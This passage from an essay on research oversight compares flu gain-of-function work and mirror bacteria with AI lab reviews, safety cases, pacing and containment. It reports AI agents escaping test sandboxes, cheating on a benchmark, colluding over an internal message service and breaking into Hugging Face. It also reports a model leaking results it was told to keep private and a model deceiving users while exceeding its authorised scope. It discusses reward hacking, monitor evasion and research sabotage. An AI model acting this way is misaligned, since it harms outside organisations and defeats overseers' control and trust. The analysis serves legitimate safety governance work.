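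The committee cannot say how large the risk is, but it can identify the evidence it needs. For the flu work, it needed evidence on whether staff would notice an infection. The laboratory could gather this by holding unannounced drills and regularly testing workers' blood for signs of past infection, which many high-containment laboratories do not do routinely. Until someone has measured how well a safeguard works, the committee should assume that it reduces the risk little or not at all. This is harsh on careful laboratories, whose precautions probably do help, but it gives them a reason to collect the data.

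It also matters who does the calculation. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field and held a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted assessors with no personal stake, but they had already publicly supported a pause. A committee should commission its own estimate, or at least have someone independent check each side's inputs.

The participants' estimates led them to different decisions. Fouchier would have restarted the research in any laboratory with precautions comparable to his. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, wanted either an indefinite pause until the work was restricted to a few specially protected laboratories or a redesign that needed no live, airborne strains. His illustration used a 10% chance of spread and 140 million deaths, both within the 2014 ranges. Fouchier (2015) replied that many of these safety arguments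 apply equally to natural pathogens and are no reason to restrict one line of research. They do apply equally, but a new strain exists only if somebody makes it, whereas a circulating virus will infect people whatever the laboratory does. Given how little anyone had measured, Klotz's restrictions seem closer to what the evidence supported.

An AI committee can use the same three factors for a model that might escape from a test, but it has much less data. No AI company has published anything like 2,044 laboratory-years of accident records. Anthropic writes that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it adds that these results don't show the risk is high either. The calculation still helps a committee find the factor that matters most. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, no committee should accept a release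 probability near zero for a test environment that nobody has tried to break out of.

### Counting the benefit with the same care

Researchers tend to describe benefits in general terms, such as preparing for pandemics, while their critics have to put numbers on the risks. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted benefits and risks held to the same standard. They compared a dangerous experiment with what the same money and staff could achieve elsewhere, since the alternative is usually another experiment. Supporters often point out that research brings discoveries nobody can foresee, which is equally true of the safer project that would replace the dangerous one.

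A committee can begin by asking what decision the result would change, and who would make it. Defenders of the flu experiments said the mutations found in ferrets would help health officials spot dangerous strains in nature. CDC scientists reported they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding such mutations in viruses there. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether those strains were more dangerous than average, so nobody could say that the findings had improved the decision. A mutation can also act differently in different viruses. The 2009 pandemic flu virus lacked one of the best-known warning signs but still killed more than 100,000 people.

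Reviewers next ask whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. For the flu work, safer methods could find some of the mutations, but only making the virus could prove that a few mutations were enough for it to spread through the air between mammals. Some supporters considered this proof the most valuable result. The proof seems to have changed little in practice, because some governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine and sceptics still doubted that the ferret results applied to people.

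Estimates of risk and benefit must also rest on the same assumptions. Fouchier argued that his viruses might be harmless to people because they had adapted to ferrets. If so, they are also a poor guide to which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave a simplified example in which a quarter of ferret-adapted strains are dangerous to humans and the rest are weak. The risk falls to a quarter of the original estimate, which is still very high, and health officials who rely on the results target the wrong strain at least three times out of four. Similarly, an AI company cannot claim that a model is too weak to help attackers but strong enough to transform the defence of computer networks, unless it can explain why defenders would gain so much more from it.

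Finally, the committee should ask who benefits. A successful flu experiment brings the researchers prestige and grants, and may help countries that can afford surveillance and vaccines, but a pandemic could reach everyone. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that other countries usually learn of such work only when a journal publishes it. In AI, the company and its customers benefit, while the owner of a server that an escaped model attacks may never have heard of either. By listing those who benefit beside those at risk, the committee can see when it is approving a risk for people who get nothing in return, though the list will not settle the decision.

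### If a rival will do it anyway

Researchers often argue that if they refuse dangerous work, someone less careful will do it. Two AI companies have written versions of this argument into their safety policies.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the other developer's.

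GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's earlier policy, which was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company's main reason is that overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

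Anthropic also said in its announcement that capability thresholds had been much harder to measure than expected, that US politics had turned towards competition and growth, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the old policy's safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers full protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's blunter argument that unilateral commitments make no sense if competitors are "blazing ahead".

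The newer policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that is close can make a strong case for its own safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If the risk from rivals is a major reason for going ahead, the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

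The main objection is that the change reverses the burden of proof. The old policy stopped work when there was doubt about safeguards, whereas version 3.0 allows work to continue when there is doubt about competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It also says that the situation it fears, where careful developers pause while reckless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause at least applies only once a rival has released something, which outsiders can examine.

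In Anthropic's defence, a pledge that a company would break under pressure protects nobody. Anthropic could also have kept the pledge and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. Changing the policy openly was better than that, but it does not make it safer to continue without adequate safeguards.

A laboratory that justifies dangerous work by pointing to its rivals may encourage more rivals to take it up. Lipsitch and Inglesby expected the prestige of the flu experiments to attract scientists in other countries, some of them in less experienced laboratories.

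Whether a rival's work justifies proceeding depends mostly on how the harm would happen. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with no safeguards, criminals can use that one, and a second model adds little to the danger of misuse. But each laboratory adds its own risk of accidents. If a rival has a 1% chance of a serious accident and a second laboratory does the same work with the same care, the total chance is about 2%. The second laboratory reduces the danger only if the rival stops, or if the work produces a defence that outweighs the added risk.

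A committee should therefore accept the argument only if the rival's work demonstrably exists, the project adds little to the harm already possible, and going ahead will not speed up anyone else. Even then, the argument only justifies catching up. A laboratory that goes beyond what its rivals have done cannot use them as its excuse. (What happens when many laboratories each make this judgement separately is a subject for the section on shared rules.)

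### Mirror life

In a few cases, scientists have advised against a goal that some of them had pursued, such as making a mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of 10 to 50 years before anyone could make one.

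In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria. The 38 scientists included some whose long-term goal had been to create them, and most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

Their argument covers the same factors as the flu calculation, but without the numbers. A release is plausible because accidents happen even in the best laboratories. Engineers could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but evolution or human error could undo this safeguard, and someone else could remove it fairly easily once the organism existed. The bacterium might then spread widely. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, and would probably fail to recognise many of this bacterium's molecules. The viruses that normally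 kill bacteria could not infect it. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

The expected benefits are small. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues did not need a precise probability to reach a decision, because the harm would be irreversible and the benefits could be obtained another way. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead, arguing that mirror organisms should not be created "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would also prohibit some earlier steps, such as making a complete mirror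 genome, but would not restrict research on mirror molecules or most work on synthetic cells.

One objection to the restrictions is that a mirror bacterium might starve, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues accept that this is a disadvantage, but they point out that common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that having few predators might make up for slower growth. Another objection is that it is too early to restrict something at least a decade away, but restrictions are probably easiest to impose before companies have invested in a product and researchers have built careers on it. Deciding which work to restrict is harder, because chemists who make ever longer mirror molecules for good reasons will gradually approach the parts of a mirror cell. The group recommends reviewing the restrictions regularly as the science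 advances, which will help only if the reviewers are willing to change them.

The most direct way to produce the compelling evidence would be to build the organism, but researchers can gather some evidence without doing so. For instance, they can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, and a strong response would weaken the case for a ban. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse describe the 300-page technical report behind the paper and conclude that, although the risks are uncertain, it is best not to find out.

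The group planned public discussions for 2025, and *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* names the National University of Singapore among the institutions involved in examining the findings. The US government went further in July 2026 by banning funding for dangerous biology, which can include work on mirror organisms. The recommendation in *Science* is still only advice for private laboratories outside that policy.

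## Review before AI training, internal use and release

In 2023, the main review at OpenAI and Microsoft came just before release. OpenAI explained that autumn that the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which approved any decision by either company to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. The board did not consider the earlier question of whether to train a model of a given size or ability. That was reasonable as long as a model could do little harm before customers had it.

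### Why the first gate moved back

In a single week of July 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which models the public had never had access to acted outside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts both. In one, models running without their usual guardrails broke into Hugging Face and went after a database that held the answers to their test. In the other, OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such events to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground.

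Internal use also creates risks that a review before release comes too late to prevent. Researchers often work with versions of a model that lack the public version's guardrails, so a malicious employee, or an outsider who gets in, has a more dangerous tool than any customer. Companies also use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic said in June that its model Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code. Transformer points out that a capable model could sabotage research quietly, by changing a few numbers or steering researchers towards dead ends. A later review of the new model might not detect the sabotage, particularly if the old model had helped write the tests.

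OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Google DeepMind had made a narrower change in September 2025. It already reviewed a safety case before the external launch of a model that had reached one of its capability thresholds, and the third version of its framework extended those reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. The change did not cover the decision to train a model.

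A company that reviews its models at every stage has four gates, and each asks something different.

| Gate | What the reviewers have to decide | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Is the laboratory ready to hold and control a stronger model? | Its security, its methods and earlier models |
| During reinforcement learning | Can this run continue without harming anyone outside? | Saved copies of the model and records of what it has done |
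| Before internal use | Can staff safely connect the model to real systems? | The trained model, in tests |
| Before release | Can strangers use it, including those who mean harm? | The trained model, in tests and in daily use by staff |

Reviewers know least before training, because the model does not exist yet and they can judge only the laboratory. They have much better evidence before release, but by then people have been exposed to the model for months.

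### OpenAI's three stages

In the process OpenAI described on 18 November 2026, one safety review takes place between research and internal deployment, and another between internal and external deployment. At each stage, the company asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. It uses four layers of protection so that if one fails, another may still prevent harm, limit it or alert staff.

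OpenAI changes how much it relies on each protection as a model moves from research to internal use and then release. During research it cannot yet count on alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend, so it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, and trains frontier models with no live internet access. A sealed sandbox would keep employees from using a model for practical work, so at that stage, IT之家 reports, the company depends more on alignment, controls built into its systems and live monitoring. It watches especially for a model that bypasses security restrictions, leaks data or sends sensitive information somewhere it should not go. After release, misuse by customers becomes a larger concern.

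The review before internal deployment is therefore the harder of the two in one respect. Before deployment, a badly behaved model might be acceptable if the sandbox is good. For deployment, the laboratory needs evidence that the model will behave well when it has the means to behave badly, and it has to gather that evidence while the model is still in the sandbox.

Part of the evidence is a model's monitorability, OpenAI's term for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI measures it during training and again before deployment. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. If a model writes there that it intends to cheat, a monitor can catch it. A model that cheats equally often without writing down its intention is more dangerous, but would get the same score on a test that only counted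 cheating.

"Sufficient" is a judgement that depends as much on the model's access as on its abilities, so a new permission should reopen the review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight. The reviews before training and internal use therefore depend mainly on practices that OpenAI has adopted voluntarily.

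### How a safety case works

A reviewer who receives 200 pages of test results still has to work out whether they add up to permission. A safety case is meant to do that work in the open. It has four parts:

- a claim, narrow enough that it could turn out to be false
- an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why they are enough to establish it
- evidence for each of the smaller claims
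- doubts, meaning the known ways in which the evidence or the argument could be wrong.

Suppose a laboratory wants to continue a reinforcement learning run for two more weeks, during which the model will make about a million attempts at repairing software in sandboxes. (Both figures are invented.) The laboratory claims that the run will not let the model act outside the sandboxes without anyone noticing. It argues that this could happen only if the model tried to get out, the sandbox failed and the monitor missed the escape.

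| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to get out | Reviewers found two tries in 10,000 sampled attempts at tasks | It may behave better when it suspects a test |
| The sandbox holds when it tries | Other strong models made 300 tries to break out, and all failed | The model in training may become better at this than they are |
| The monitor notices an escape | It caught 95 of 100 staged escapes | Staged escapes may be more obvious than real ones |

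A reviewer can combine these lines, each reassuring on its own, to estimate the risk of an unnoticed escape. At a rate of two in 10,000, there would be about 200 tries over the whole run. After 300 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of thumb used for accident records in the previous section. At that rate, about two of the 200 tries would succeed. The monitor misses one in 20, which leaves an average of 0.1 unnoticed escapes, or roughly a one in ten chance of at least one in a fortnight. Few committees would accept those odds, even though most escapes would probably do no serious harm.

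The multiplication also assumes that the three failures are unrelated. A model that can find a hole in a sandbox may also be able to avoid the monitor. If the monitor missed half of the real escapes, the expected number would rise from 0.1 to 1.

The reviewer should refuse this case, but the laboratory can use it to see what to fix. If ten times as many break-out attempts all failed, the upper limit would fall to about 0.1% and the chance of an unnoticed escape to about one in 100. Removing the physical network connection would probably be better, because the second claim would no longer depend on how many attacks the testers had time to try. More staged escapes would help less, because the doubt there is about how realistic they are.

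### What OpenAI would require during training

OpenAI published guidelines on 28 September 2026 that suggest what such a document should contain before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

Some of the technical requirements aim to stop training from teaching the model bad behaviour. A model can earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and each such reward makes it more likely to do it again. OpenAI would have both AI agents and people check the training data, and would adjust the graders, the programs that score the model's work, to penalise cheating. The automated graders should not have access to the chain of thought. If they did, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning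 while still cheating, and the monitors would lose their best source of information.

Other requirements concern the quality of the evidence. Developers should track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and set a level of recognition that blocks the run. They should also attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from the run itself. This addresses the second doubt in the example above, that the model may become more capable than the attackers used to test the sandbox. Asking a frontier model to break out creates a new risk, so OpenAI wants a safety analysis first. Records of what the agents did should be stored where nobody can alter them.

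The proposal is stricter about who decides. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, several senior leaders would review the safety case, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each could veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. If a model turns out to be misaligned, the laboratory should also be able to trace where it has used that model, for example to produce training data or grade another model, so that it can undo the effects.

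Leadership can overrule OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but under the September proposal any one person with a veto can stop a run if unconvinced, even when other leaders disagree. However, everyone with a veto is a senior manager at the same company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his AI newsletter thezvi, suggests also giving vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't limited to one level of management.

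Performance reviews that tie a leader's pay to avoiding incidents could encourage the leader to prevent them, but also to call them minor. A clear definition of an incident would help, and thezvi wants it to cover any attempt by the model, even one that a safeguard blocked or that the model gave up for tactical reasons. The guidelines also call for pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. This lets staff object without accusing a colleague of carelessness.

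### Where the method fits AI badly

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, aims to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. It defines a safety case as an argument about a system "in a given context", which is hard to apply to a model that is still in training. An airliner that leaves the factory next month will be nearly identical to the one inspectors approved, but a model in reinforcement learning changes with every update, so a case that was sound on Monday may no longer apply by Friday. OpenAI cites a similar problem, the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", to explain its own doubts about rigour. A partial remedy is to give each case an expiry point, such as a number of training steps or a score on a test of hacking ability, after which the run stops until somebody renews the case.

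A safety case can also cover only the dangers its writers have thought of. The three claims in the example above leave out theft of the model by an employee, and a reader checking the table line by line would not notice the omission. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to consider whether their list of remaining risks is complete. But thezvi still worries about relying on lists, and doubts that all the measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

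It also matters who writes the document, because the team that wants to train the model knows the most about it but has the strongest reason to find it safe. In a later issue on risk assessments that the law might require, thezvi could not see how to specify a report that xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would find hard to game if they chose to. A laboratory can reduce this problem by paying a second team to challenge the case for safety and showing the reviewers that team's full findings.

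Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagrees on a more basic point in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that the current science of risk assessment makes disputed judgement calls unavoidable. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which can be measured without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. But a cap applies equally to careful and reckless runs, so it can slow a laboratory down without helping it decide which runs to stop.

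The documents still have some value because critics can challenge a written argument. The invented case failed because its numbers were written down and could be checked. Despite the criticism, thezvi thought that a full version of OpenAI's proposal would be "miles ahead of where we are today", but OpenAI had only begun to put the guidelines into practice.

### Anthropic's delay before pretraining

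On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a decision at the first of these stages, before training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks that companies need to slow AI development enough to steer it, but rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He presents Anthropic's measures as first steps, which he hopes to formalise over time.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. In the meantime, it moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing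 how many of the problems were serious. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial", according to WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing the competitive advantage Anthropic gives up, whereas Lifland estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland's modelling suggests a median delay of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. A late start to one training run does little to delay those capabilities if the company's researchers carry on with everything else.

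The decision also has benefits besides delay. If thieves would have stolen the new model through one of those 18,000 holes, closing it did more good than the six-week delay. Laboratories that want to copy the decision can use its condition that pretraining starts when security and alignment are good enough, rather than automatically in January. But Anthropic decides what is good enough. thezvi similarly complains that Amodei promises to stop altogether if he comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely, but does not explain how Anthropic would find that out.

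### The 14-day rule

Under its other new measure, which covers internal use, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a stronger one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing a waiting period to the control rod of a nuclear reactor. He adopts the 14 days "as an experiment" and recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

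Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. On his optimistic assumption that AI would need six more generations to reach the dangerous level, six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days.

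Two groups have estimated the effect with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project.

| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for 60 days |

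The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. They are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in September pacing might provide. The estimates are very uncertain, and their agreement is weak evidence because both groups used the same underlying model. Lifland also assumes that the company applies the wait to every small improvement, whereas Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier. He still considers the 14-day wait worthwhile, partly as practice.

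One weakness of the rule as a safeguard is that the waiting period ends on the 15th day whatever anyone has learned, whereas a review lets work proceed only once reviewers are satisfied. Anthropic could fix this without lengthening the wait if it required a named set of tests during the 14 days and a decision at the end.

Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a software developer on the blog Tech Trenches. The developer objects that the company decides for itself which work qualifies. This is difficult to decide even in good faith, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research and also improves the product. The post suggests that one check could be a log of which jobs used the new model, open to someone outside the team.

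The same post makes the case that the announcement was self-serving. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before the essay. In its prospectus of 26 October, it had already told investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and described this as a risk to the business. The essay then presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and Anthropic kept releasing products that were ready for sale, including two models on 9 November.

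The share price is weak evidence either way. It rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, as WPXI reports, but Tech Trenches acknowledges that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement to investors in its prospectus would carry legal risk. A measure can also be good publicity and still reduce risk. The stronger complaint is that outsiders cannot verify the dates or the 14 days, whatever Anthropic's motives were.

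### GPT-6.1 Astra, a refusal at the last gate

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that the new model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly which actions it had taken. It also went beyond its authorised scope, continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

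This was separate from the pause in training that OpenAI had announced the week before, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. That pause did not include GPT-6.1 Astra. The company hoped to keep the base model, the product of pretraining, and put it through further reinforcement learning, so the refusal sent the project back one stage but did not end it.

Jain gave the reasons for the decision and Sam Altman, the chief executive, defended it on television, but neither said which person or committee made it. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against release, or managers may have already dropped the model. Without knowing which happened, outsiders cannot judge whether the review works.

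Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. He may well be right, which limits what can be concluded from the case. An assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is both a poor product and a dangerous one, so safety and commercial interest supported the same decision. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that also made attacking a power grid much easier.

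Comparing a new model with the previous one can show whether it has got worse. But if the previous model was already too deceptive, a new model that was equally deceptive would pass. A laboratory also needs a fixed limit, which it should set before anyone sees the results.

Both faults matter inside the company too. Employees can connect a model to internal code and infrastructure that no customer could reach, and a model that goes beyond its instructions can do more damage there. When a laboratory refuses to release a model for reasons like these, it should reconsider its approval for internal use the same day.

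## Containing approved work and stopping it

A committee usually attaches conditions to its approval, and each condition has to be specific enough to check. "Suitable isolation" is too vague, because two people could disagree about whether the laboratory had complied. The table gives six conditions, with invented figures, for a hypothetical test of how well an AI model can hack.

| Condition | What the approval might require |
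|---|---|
| Access | No route to the internet or to systems that other projects use |
| Scale | At most 500 copies of the model, each working for up to four hours |
| Person in charge | One named engineer, with a named deputy for nights and weekends |
| Monitoring | Software checks every action, and a person answers alerts at any hour |
| Stop rule | Any contact with an outside system ends the test |
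| End date | Permission lapses after two weeks unless the committee renews it |

One person has to be in charge, because when an alert goes to a whole team, each member may assume someone else is dealing with it. An end date makes somebody review a test that has become routine. The committee should write the stop rule before the work begins, since people close to finishing a test will find reasons to finish it.

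### Matching containment to the hazard

Biologists choose their containment from a scale of four biosafety levels. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more.

1. For microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, staff can work at an open bench.
2. For germs that cause moderate disease, such as salmonella, the laboratory restricts entry. Staff use ventilated cabinets for any step that could spray germs into the air.
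3. For germs that can cause serious disease when people inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, the laboratory adds two sets of self-closing doors and a constant inward flow of air.
4. For the most dangerous germs, such as the Ebola virus, staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets.

The right level depends on the procedure as well as the germ. A hospital can test blood samples for HIV at level 2, but a laboratory that grows large, concentrated batches of the virus should use level 3.

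OpenAI has adopted a rough equivalent, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). The company's strictest security applies to all work with its model Astra and to all hacking-related work with any model. It requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests.

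The comparison with biology fails in two ways. Unlike a bacterium in a dish, a capable model may try many ways to get out. Biologists also usually know roughly how dangerous an organism is before they choose a containment level, but an AI company often runs a test to find out how dangerous its model is. The company should therefore contain the model for the most dangerous result the test could plausibly give, which OpenAI did not do in July 2026.

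### The test that reached Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before deployment. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), staff left some safeguards off so the results would reflect the models' full ability.

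OpenAI relied on isolation instead. It assumed that the agents, separate copies of the models working on different tasks, could not reach the internet or one another. It had tested the isolation, but the agents found flaws nobody had known about.

The agents had plenty of time to look. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. Many agents tried to cheat instead of giving up, and they used an internal service to exchange messages. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed there, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join in.

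A committee could therefore have reduced the risk by limiting the agents' working time and removing the tasks that no model had solved. But both changes would have made the test worse at measuring the models' maximum ability.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the automated scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

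#### The missed warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack.

- **Late May:** An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. These were training runs, before the July test.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
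- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the internal service. They closed the gaps they knew about and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It began to suspect its own models only after another alert, on 19 July, and publicly confirmed on 21 July that they were responsible.

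Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act is the more serious problem for research oversight. Staff treated each event as a fault to repair or an alert to close, and apparently nobody asked whether the work should still be allowed to run. On 27 June they were also watching a hacking test, so signs of hacking may have looked normal. A rule that work must stop for committee review after any unapproved internet access would have applied in May.

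OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of this activity in May. Software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble already covered many training runs and most internal coding, but OpenAI had not applied it to these tests, even though the company had left the models without their usual safeguards.

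The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned repairs, so the account of the missed warnings comes from the company. That account is fairly credible because it embarrasses OpenAI, but no independent investigator has established why the people on call let the test continue.

### When a partner runs the test

Outside organisations sometimes test a laboratory's models. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that incidents involving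 the same institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

When such a test goes wrong, the developer and the tester can each blame the other. The tester built the environment and may have left a connection open. The developer supplied a powerful model, perhaps with its safeguards off, and may not have explained what it could do.

The developer should have the main responsibility to the public because it knows the most about the model and can usually withdraw access at any moment. It also shaped the model's behaviour, even if it did not leave the connection open. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. If the model had stopped when it saw that evidence, the tester's mistake would have done much less harm.

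In the United States, a laboratory may send a select agent, one of the pathogens and toxins on the federal list, only to a recipient registered to hold it. An AI company could similarly refuse to supply a model to a partner until the company itself has checked the partner's containment.

The tester would still be responsible for running the test as agreed. The contract should name the person on each side who confirms the isolation before the test starts, require that alerts go to both sides, and allow either side to stop the test alone. It should also specify who warns an outside organisation if the model reaches its systems, because an attack could continue while the two companies consult their lawyers.

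Giving the developer this much control could make the test less independent. A government institute tests models partly to check on their developers, and a developer might stop a test because the results look bad. The contract can discourage this by requiring the developer to explain a stop in writing within a day and by letting the tester keep and publish what it has found.

### The new rules, and their first test

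In its August rules, OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring software detecting worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the software pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company reports that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

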